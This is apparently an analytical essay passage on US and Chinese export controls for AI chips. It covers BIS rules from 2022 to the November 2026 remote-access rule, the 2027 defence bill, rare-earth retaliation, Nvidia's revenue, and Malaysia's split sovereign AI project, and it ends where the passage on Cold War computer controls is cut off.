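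Refusing only military customers doesn't keep chips from an army, because a university or a shopping site can buy the same chip and then hand it over, or hand over a model trained on it. American officials have therefore controlled exports of the chip to any buyer in China. In November 2026 they gave mostly military reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026): better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

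*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, is a well-known statement of the strategic case. They argue that a state far ahead in AI could dominate the others, so its rivals would not let it get that far ahead. Rivals would threaten to sabotage the leading project, at first through cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, through attacks on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to treat AI chips somewhat like fissile material, with licences for sales, records of where the chips are, and firmware that could disable a chip outside its approved location.

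In their scheme, tracking chips is mainly a way to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, which the United States and China both have reason to want. The great powers restrain each other by threatening sabotage, which requires them to see each other's projects. Spies and satellites might be enough to find the largest data centres, so rivalry could lead states to watch each other's compute closely without a shared registry or any agreement.

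The military case also depends on which kind of AI matters in war. A drone can recognise targets using a small, cheap processor that export rules for data-centre chips don't cover. Large clusters matter more for training the most capable general models, running many hacking agents at once and designing weapons by simulation. If small specialised systems turn out to decide wars, controls on AI chips will give little military advantage to the countries that impose them.

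### How American controls widened

Five American rules since 2022 fit the prediction fairly well.

| Rule | Gap | New duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls concerned named buyers and military users, so other Chinese companies could buy freely | Get a licence to sell powerful chips to China | Chip designers and exporters |
| October 2023 | Nvidia sold chips just under the limits, and Chinese companies could buy through foreign subsidiaries | Get a licence under stricter limits, and check where the buyer's parent company is | Chip designers, exporters and server makers |
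| December 2024 | Chinese companies could add foreign memory to their own processors | Get a licence to sell HBM to China | Memory makers in South Korea and the United States |
| January 2025 | A customer could order AI chips from a foundry and hide what they were for | Treat advanced processors as controlled AI chips until there is evidence that they are not | Foundries and packaging firms |
| November 2026 | Chinese companies could rent chips abroad | Get a licence to supply or run data centres that rent them large amounts of compute | Chip exporters and data-centre owners |

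The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip reached 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Large training runs need chips to exchange data quickly. Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H800, that calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links were evidently not much of an obstacle.

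BIS dropped the condition about links in October 2023. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) sets out the test that replaced it: besides chips that reach 4,800, the main control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that pack enough of that power into a small area. This "performance density" is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, and the limit is 5.92. Without it, a company could have cut the H100's design into four small chips with a TPP of about 3,950 each, all of them legal. Each small chip would have the same density as the whole:

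15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

That is more than three times the limit. The same rule extended the licensing requirement to dozens of countries besides China, and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was below the new limits but had fast memory.

A Chinese company could also avoid buying American chips. Huawei designed its own, but it depended on foreign factories for HBM. In December 2024 BIS set a limit that every HBM product then in production exceeded, and it used the foreign direct product rule to apply the limit to South Korean makers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* reports that the bureau also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies subject to special licence requirements. Squire Patton Boggs's *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*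 interprets the memory control as a way to prevent loopholes, and notes that the same package let American companies keep supplying some less advanced Chinese factories.

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which could not legally make chips for Huawei. The die was traced to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had been a TSMC customer. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS described the rule partly as help for foundries and packaging firms that had asked for clearer procedures.

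A foundry cannot easily tell from a customer's design files what a processor will do, but it can count the transistors. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry that uses an advanced process must presume that a processor is a controlled AI chip unless it has evidence that the chip is allowed. Previously, the government had to show that the foundry had made a forbidden chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) and a trusted firm packages it.

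### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

None of these rules prevented a Chinese company from renting these chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, because nothing crossed a border. BIS repeated this conclusion in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in a foreign data centre.

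BIS closed most of this gap with a rule on 19 November 2026. The rule calls the chips "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" because a presidential order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents. "SI" in the rule means ordinary AI, and the chips are the same ones BIS had controlled before.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The rule also covers customers with offices elsewhere if their ultimate parent company is in one of those places. BIS will review applications case by case. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. Exporters, data centres and foreign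 foundries must all investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by the TPP of one chip gives the number a customer can use without triggering the rule:

- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 chips

Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 H100s for a data centre near Osaka and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese online retailer that wants to train a language model. Those 1,000 chips have a total TPP of 15.8 million, so an exporter that knows of the plan needs a licence. If the retailer rents only 700, their total TPP is about 11 million and the rule does not apply. If the Japanese company increases the rental to 1,000 chips after a year, it must get a licence itself, even though the chips have already arrived.

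Moving half the work to a second site would not avoid the limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to linked data centres together if their operators network them to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Building the chips into a Japanese server would not help either. US law usually exempts foreign products in which American parts make up only a small share of the value, but this exemption does not apply when a company knows that the chips are for a forbidden use.

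Some data centres were already renting this much compute to Chinese companies before the rule came out. These data centres have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS says they otherwise "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot easily seize chips in another country, so its main threat is to withhold future ones. That threat is serious for a data centre that expects to replace its chips every few years and cannot buy comparable ones elsewhere. According to lawyers at Morrison Foerster, BIS also made "contestable" claims about whether some of the earlier arrangements were legal.

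BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because it does not see them as the same security threat. This exemption will be hard to police. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, develops both recommender systems and large language models, and both can run on the same kinds of chip. To tell which one a customer is running, someone would have to examine the work or trust the customer's description of it.

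The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. American companies and their subsidiaries do not need these licences if the exporter reports the shipments, so a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one. The American company would still need a licence to rent large numbers of those chips to Chinese firms. BIS threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion, which puts pressure on governments as well as companies.

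BIS gave foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption. The remaining ways depend on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is located. The change is meant to cover companies in restricted countries that design their own chips and have them made elsewhere.

### How much the rule catches

The limit is low compared with the largest training runs. A developer using 760 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. The largest runs now exceed 10^26, roughly 40 times as many. A Chinese company that wants to train a leading model on rented foreign chips will therefore need somebody to hold a licence, unless it can spread the run over many sites without anyone noticing that they are linked. A run of 10^27 operations would need 290,000 H100s, or about 380 sites just under the limit, and the traffic between them would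 probably make them linked data centres under the rule.

TPP measures speed, so the limit restricts how much compute a company can use at once, not how much it uses over time. A company that rented 750 H100s for a year would stay below the limit and could perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations. A company that rented 3,000 for a month would exceed it but perform only a third as many. The rule is therefore better at stopping large, fast projects than at limiting the total compute that Chinese companies get from abroad. Because methods are improving quickly, 750 chips could also train a much better model in 2028 than in 2026.

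Data centres inside the United States seem to be another gap. BIS describes the rule as a control on overseas data centres, and a chip sale between two American companies is not an export. A Chinese company might then rent chips in Virginia that it can no longer rent in Malaysia. But American officials can investigate an American data centre operator more easily than a foreign one, and they could close this gap with a rule for domestic cloud companies.

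Despite these gaps, the rule requires the owner of a foreign data centre to keep checking who its customers are and how much they rent for as long as it has the chips. Earlier licences mostly concerned a shipment, and an exporter's work was largely over when the chips arrived. Licence applications will also give BIS a partial list of the large foreign sites that serve Chinese companies. Of the five rules, this one comes closest to continuing oversight, although BIS still depends on what the owners tell it.

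### Whether each gap forced the next control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the November rule "a logical extension of existing controls", which is almost exactly what the argument predicts. The series of controls has also continued through a change of president and party. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House presented its "super intelligence" order together with an industry agreement, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Seven weeks later the same administration put new duties on data centres around the world. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and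 directed its release. Rivalry with China can evidently lead a government to regulate AI even when it has little wish to do so for other reasons.

But the timing suggests that a gap in the controls does not force governments to close it. BIS issued its foundry rule within three months of the discovery of a TSMC die in a Huawei chip. It took four years to act on rented chips, which had been an obvious way around the controls since October 2022, even though BIS asked for public comments on the problem in October 2023 and the House of Representatives passed a bill about it in September 2024. BIS probably acted faster on foundries because that rule affected a few manufacturers that had little sympathy for a customer who had deceived them, while a rule on renting affected cloud companies and friendly governments in many countries.

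The United States has also loosened its controls. The November rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, and the five newly restricted countries are a much smaller group than BIS had in mind in January 2025. In January 2026, BIS eased its policy on H200 exports to China. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS has expanded its controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", which fits the record better than the idea that controls can only tighten.

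### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may soon write part of this policy into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets policy for the US armed forces. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so legislators try to attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In July 2026 the House passed its version of the 2027 bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A new text of more than 4,000 pages, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 8 December. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it before it could become law.

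*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in the bill's new text. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over chip exports, another measure would require businesses to track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the AI Overwatch Act and secured its inclusion in the bill, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026).

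The act would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. BIS is already unlikely to license them, because a B200 exceeds both of the limits for case-by-case review, so the act would mainly stop the president from allowing the sales by changing BIS's policy, as he did with the H200. The version that a House committee approved in January 2026 had a longer ban, of at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). If the president signs the bill in December, the 18-month ban will expire in mid-2028.

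Congress would also get a chance to object to individual licences. Under the original bill of December 2025, the administration would notify Congress before it approved exports of advanced AI chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela's Maduro government, and Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale with a joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. That version would also have ended existing licences and limited general ones, which cover a whole class of sales, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*.

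FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, compares this procedure to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. A joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and it is the president's own administration that wants to approve the sale. Congress came close in 2019, when it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them. A more dependable benefit would be that legislators learned about large sales before they happened and could make them politically damaging.

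According to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom Shepardson and Freifeld cite, the bill would also oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS has just imposed this requirement by regulation, which a later administration could withdraw on its own, whereas it would need Congress to remove a statutory duty.

Rivalry between states was only part of the reason these measures reached the bill. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the measures gained momentum from a scandal over Nvidia's connection to a former executive of Megaspeed, a company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill without the chip measures, which he thought would harm the American industry. Without the scandal, a majority might have agreed with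 him.

### China's controls on rare earths

China also controls exports of materials that American factories and armed forces need. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its memory controls, the Chinese commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three metals with military and electronic uses. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and precision machines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. The licence requirement was a response to President Trump's tariffs, not to a chip control, but it showed how much pressure China could apply, as carmakers in several countries ran short of magnets within weeks.

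The United States retaliated in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, including products from Synopsys and Cadence. It lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments.

A larger confrontation began over a gap in the Entity List. A blacklisted company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list, so at the end of September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which added thousands of businesses. Ten days later China announced its widest controls yet on rare earths. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export a product from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. China would review licence applications case by case if the rare earths were for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible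 military uses.

This closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Each government now claimed authority over what factories in other countries could sell. The two presidents met in South Korea at the end of October, and in November each side suspended its new rule for a year. The licence requirements China introduced in April and the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in place.

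The episode is evidence both for and against the argument. As the argument predicts, a gap in the controls first led to a wider control to close it. But rivalry then led to retaliation, which reopened the gap. A rival that controls something essential can make further tightening too damaging, and the newest and broadest controls are the easiest to give up in negotiations because companies have not yet adapted to them.

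### Whether tightening helps the rival

Critics of the controls object that escalation is a choice. When officials find a gap, they can widen the control, enforce it better, tolerate the leak or abandon the control altogether. The United States has done all of these since 2022. Widening the controls may also help the industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese AI company that cannot get Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, even if it thinks they are worse. Huawei then gets revenue, experience and customers who adapt their software to its products. The export control thus protects Huawei from competition at American expense, much as a tariff would.

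Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Its *Made in China 2025* plan dates from 2015, and they think Beijing would have subsidised Huawei anyway. They add that the controls restrict Huawei's supply as well as its competitors' sales. Extra demand is of limited use to Huawei if it cannot get enough memory or advanced machines, and its share of sales was still small at the end of 2025. The controls do both increase demand for Huawei's chips and limit its supply, and nobody can observe what it would have sold without them. The reply is more convincing for controls on memory and machines, which directly limit what China can make, than for controls on finished chips, which mostly change whose chips Chinese companies buy.

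Oversight involves a trade-off between keeping chips away from China and knowing where they are. BIS can attach conditions to an Nvidia chip sold to a Chinese company, but it has no control over a Chinese chip made in China. If tighter controls speed up Huawei's growth, the United States will oversee a shrinking share of the world's compute.

Rivalry also gives each government a reason to watch the other's chips and conceal its own. Neither China nor the United States has much reason to publish a list of its military data centres. American export rules do not cover chips that American companies buy and use at home, and most AI compute is in the United States. The controls that rivalry has produced so far could therefore become much stricter and still leave most of the world's AI chips out of any shared record.

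## The argument that demand for chips will keep the present arrangement

Someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that the United States and China are rivals can still expect the present arrangement to last, because the countries and companies that would have to accept closer supervision are better off without it.

If Malaysia required every data centre on its soil to register its chips and admit foreign inspectors, owners would face new costs and have to reveal their customers, so some would build in Thailand or Indonesia instead. Malaysia would lose investment without bringing those chips under supervision. Each host country therefore has a reason to wait for its neighbours to go first. Nvidia also has reason to prefer that none of them act, since customers who dislike supervision may buy fewer chips.

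The commercial argument is that nearly every government wants AI chips in its own country, sellers want the revenue, and neither will accept a supervisor. The industrial argument is that governments that pay for a national chip industry want it to succeed and will shield it from foreign inspection. Both arguments lead to the same forecast, but the two motives can lead to different policies. A government that wants Nvidia's best chips might agree to inspections to get them. A government with its own chip factories has less to gain from that bargain, and may keep Nvidia's chips out so that its own companies can grow.

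### Who makes the case

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, has argued that selling chips to China would help keep it dependent on American technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). By this reasoning, the United States loses influence as well as money when it refuses a sale.

American trade groups make a related argument against rules that apply to chips after their sale. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter to Congress opposing a bill that would require location tracking on advanced chips. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology is harmful", because foreigners would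 stop trusting American products. There is some evidence for this. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors, which Nvidia denied.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would cede strategic markets to foreign competitors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected that the rule pressed countries to choose between the United States and China, and that some might choose China. The foundation accepts some controls and has long preferred those that allied producers share, because buyers cannot get around them by switching suppliers.

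Most of these organisations argue that governments should not extend oversight, which is different from predicting that they won't. Nvidia evidently thinks they might, since it warned investors in its report for the quarter to July 2026 that regulatory restrictions on its support for other companies' AI models could materially affect its business.

Governments that buy advanced chips dislike needing another country's permission to get them, though they rarely campaign against oversight itself. The European Commission complained about the AI Diffusion Rule partly because it gave some EU members freer access to chips than others. The rule would also have capped purchases by India and the Gulf states, among others. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) links the growth of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a government can run under its own control, to the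 unpredictability of American policy. A country that can't predict what Washington will allow next year has good reason not to rely on the United States for everything.

Exporting countries want to protect sales too. Roll Call reports that the Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf to the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment.

### How much revenue is at stake

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that revenue. The table gives a regional breakdown for the July quarter and the three financial years before it, which end in January. The annual figures come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of part of Nvidia's annual report.

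| Customer's headquarters | Year to January 2024 ($ billion) | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.5 | 77.5 | 149.6 | 60.1 |
| Taiwan | 14.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 27.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 12.3 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Everywhere else | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 60.9 | 130.5 | 215.9 | 96.2 |

Nvidia can prosper without selling its best processors in China. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 20% to 9% in two years, while the company's total revenue grew 3.5-fold. Its revenue forecast of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

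Nvidia's regional revenue figures are a poor guide to where its chips end up, because it assigns each sale to the place where the direct buyer has its headquarters. Most of the Taiwanese revenue probably comes from server makers whose machines go to other countries. The Gulf, South-East Asia, India and Europe are all in the table's last row, which accounts for 1.3% of the July quarter's revenue, but their data centres buy much more than that through companies such as Dell and Foxconn. Nobody could work out from these accounts how much the Malaysian or Saudi market is worth to Nvidia.

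The $7.9 billion in the Chinese row is also hard to interpret. Licensed H200 sales made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the July quarter, so they account for less than $0.9 billion of it. Gaming cards and car chips could explain the rest only if Chinese customers had bought nearly all of the $7.2 billion in products that Nvidia sold worldwide outside data centres. Some of the money probably came from networking equipment and other data-centre products, including parts for servers that Chinese manufacturers sell abroad.

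Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers may give it a stronger motive to keep the present arrangement than last quarter's sales do. In the spring of 2026 it had committed to buy $119 billion of future supply, mostly memory and manufacturing capacity, and that figure rose to $279 billion by July and $390 billion by October. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements, but it is planning for several years of very high demand. A rule that stopped it from selling to a large group of countries in 2028 could leave it paying for capacity it didn't need.

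### What buyer governments are building

The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, the same month. India's government approved a $1.2 billion programme in 2024, and by late 2025 it had gathered more than 38,000 GPUs that researchers and start-ups can rent at a subsidised price. The European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

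The American government wants to supply these projects. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete American AI systems. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and security measures, and federal agencies can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The Commerce Department therefore promotes the same chips that its bureau, BIS, restricts. The companies must still obey the export rules, but officials who have spent months arranging a sale will be reluctant to see a licence application fail.

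These projects support only half of the commercial argument. They show that governments want chips at home, but several of the buyers have accepted supervision to get them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let Humain and the Emirati company G42 each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements, and both companies agreed. Buyers may prefer to have no conditions, but they will often accept them rather than go without chips.

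### Malaysia's two systems

Malaysia is the clearest recent case of a buyer trying not to depend on one power, though it did not plan this. In September 2026 its government was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a project that would give it more control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The project had a budget of 2 billion ringgit (nearly $500 million). The United States had already warned countries about those chips, as Stan (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*.

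In late October the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and asked him to include American companies in the project. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the call, which relies on unnamed sources. The result is a plan for two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese.

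凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, describes more of the bargaining. Rubio pointed out that Malaysia had made room for Huawei in its 5G mobile network, where the Swedish company Ericsson also had a contract, and said it should do the same for American companies in AI. Malaysian officials did not like the request. The United States offered $50 million towards the second system, and Malaysia prepared to agree. IBM would lead the American group, with Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business as members, and American chip restrictions would not affect their system.

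The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) describes Malaysia as determined to avoid taking sides between the United States and China. But its officials designed a single platform for all government data, including secret data, and divided it only after Washington pressed them. They are still working out how the two systems will operate together and which data each will hold. If each holds different data, Malaysia may depend on two foreign suppliers instead of one, because losing either would cut it off from part of its records. The split would make Malaysia safer only if each system could take over the other's work.

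The arrangement makes chips harder to track, because American reporting conditions could cover only the Nvidia chips and a complete record would need help from China or Malaysia. But the quantities are small. If Malaysia spent the project's entire budget of about $480 million on H100s at $25,000 each, it would get about 19,000, or little more than 0.1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by early 2026.

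Malaysia's commercial data centres matter much more. They have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), about 200 times the budget of the national project. When BIS announced its November restrictions, the government told data centres to comply, whereas the strong form of the commercial argument implies that Malaysia would have resisted American supervision there most of all. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify all 117 approved projects and was investigating alleged re-exports.

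The sellers also complied. Within about a week of the rule, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it studied the licensing requirements, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). Nobody had said whether the halt was temporary.

Because the rule covered several neighbouring countries at once, Malaysia had less reason to fear that an investor would move to one of them. An exporting state can solve that problem for host countries by imposing the same terms on all of them. But Malaysia and Nvidia accepted an American licensing rule, and neither agreed to a shared registry or international inspections. The episode is therefore consistent with a weaker forecast in which licensing becomes stricter and nothing else changes.

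### Whether refused sales go to rivals

Sellers often say that a refused sale hurts them more than it hurts the buyer, because the buyer will get chips from somebody else. Suppose a government refuses the sale of Q chips, and other suppliers replace a share b of them. Then:

Chips the buyer goes without = (1 − b) × Q

Sales the seller loses = Q

A seller that loses an order for 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, roughly the number in one planned European gigafactory, loses $2.5 billion in revenue whatever the value of b.

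| Share replaced (b) | Chips the buyer goes without | Sales the seller loses | Revenue lost for each chip kept from the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90,000 | 100,000 | about $27,800 |
| 0.7 | 30,000 | 100,000 | about $83,300 |

The refusal achieves most of what the government wanted if the buyer can replace only 10% of the refused chips with a competitor's (b = 0.1). If the buyer can replace 70% (b = 0.7), the refusal costs the seller three times as much for each chip the buyer goes without, and a competitor charging the same price collects $1.75 billion.

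Nobody knows the value of b, which differs between countries and changes over time. It should exclude the chips Huawei would have sold anyway. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. The drop is evidence that rivals gained market share, but it does not show what the refused customers did, because the market was growing and the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy local chips.

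For a large order, b is probably low at first, since Huawei has few chips to spare. The sellers' more serious claim is that the competitor will grow on the sales it gains and replace more of each order in later years. If b rose in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.7 over five years, with orders of 100,000 chips each year, the buyer would go without 300,000 of the 500,000 chips it ordered, but only 30,000 of those in the last year. A government that cares most about the next two or three years might think blocking the sales is worthwhile, while one that expects a contest lasting decades might not.

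The calculation also treats a replacement chip as equal to the original. If each replacement does only a fraction r of the work, the buyer's loss, counted in original chips, is (1 − b × r) × Q. With b = 0.7 and r = 0.5, that is 65,000 chips instead of 30,000. The buyer could compensate by buying more of the weaker chips, but it would need a supplier with enough of them, and more electricity and space. The performance gap therefore matters as much as the number of chips a competitor can ship.

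### When the seller can find another buyer

The seller loses the whole sale only if nobody else wants the chips, and while demand exceeds supply, the seller can usually find another customer. If it resells a share s of a refused order of Q chips, it loses (1 − s) × Q sales. For an order of 100,000 chips with s = 0.9, that is 10,000 sales, or $250 million. At b = 0.1, the buyer would still go without 90,000 chips.

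Nvidia said in its July-quarter report that it faced some supply constraints on its newest systems, and its revenue rose 20% the next quarter. Refusing Blackwell or Rubin sales to China therefore probably costs the company little at present. Refusals mostly change which customers get the chips first, and they may benefit American cloud companies, which compete for the same supply.

Chips made for one country, such as the H20, are harder to resell. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on the H20 in early 2025, when new licence requirements left it with excess stock and purchase obligations. It took a charge of $0.4 billion on the H200 in the first half of its 2027 financial year. The reply also depends on the shortage continuing. If demand slows after Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of supply, s will fall, and the company will have much more to gain from opening closed markets.

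The H200 case also counts against the sellers' claim. The American government licensed sales of the chip to specific Chinese customers, but Nvidia reported that the Chinese government restricted the sales and that Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed. If Beijing will limit purchases even when Washington allows them, lifting American controls will win back less of the market than the simple calculation suggests.

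### Strong demand and smuggling

Demand also makes smuggling profitable. Chatham House argues that rapidly growing demand makes export controls hard to enforce, and describes a lucrative grey market for chips that is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. A server with eight H100s at $25,000 each contains $200,000 of chips. If a buyer who cannot get a licence will pay 50% more, a smuggler makes $100,000 on one server before expenses, and $100 million on a thousand.

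Strong demand can sustain chip smuggling, which supporters of the commercial argument can take as a sign that controls will fail. But it can also lead to more oversight, because governments can respond to smuggling with stricter rules, as the United States did in November with its licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries. Stricter licensing can then make smuggling worse for a while, since fewer legal chips mean higher prices on the grey market.

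Even a Malaysian data centre that never broke a rule now needs licences because of what other companies may have done. Owners in that position might come to prefer a registry or location checks if these let them prove where their chips are and get new ones faster. The Information Technology Industry Council instead expects visible American control to drive customers away. Different customers could react differently, probably depending on whether their alternative to a tracked Nvidia chip is an untracked Nvidia chip, a Huawei chip or nothing.

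### Why a government might keep inspectors out of its factories

A complete registry must start with the number of chips that leave each factory. A government may not want a rival to know that number, how many chips on each wafer work, which suppliers the factory depends on, or how much of its output goes to the armed forces. The information would also help the rival design better export controls. If inspectors found that a Chinese factory had plenty of processors but could not get enough memory, American officials would learn that their memory restrictions were working and where to tighten them.

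The industrial argument is therefore strongest for China, which is trying to build a chip supply that the United States cannot cut off. China's restrictions on the H200 fit this aim, since they put its own chip industry ahead of the computing power that Chinese AI companies would have gained. The restrictions also count against the commercial argument that demand will overcome political obstacles, because China's government limited the trade even though a willing seller had its licences.

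Europe and India are in a weaker position to refuse inspections. Both subsidise chip factories but still buy their advanced AI chips from American companies, so the United States could make factory inspections a condition of supply. Doing so would invite demands to inspect American factories in return.

A country can also protect an industry while letting inspectors in. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, and the host country can hide trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Chip factories would be harder to inspect on these terms because inspectors would want to know the factories' output, which a government in China's position has the most reason to conceal.

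## Whether export controls survive commercial pressure

If the argument from demand is right, governments will relax export controls once they cost their companies enough money. The United States has restricted exports of computing hardware in two periods, which can help test this. From 1949 it kept powerful computers from communist countries, but by 2002 it had raised its limits so far that a company could sell China a large commercial server without a licence. It began to restrict AI chips in 2022 and has relaxed several of those restrictions since 2025.

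### Computer controls during the Cold War

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on a list of restricted goods, and any member could block another's sale of them. The American government could, for example, stop a French company from selling a listed computer to Poland.

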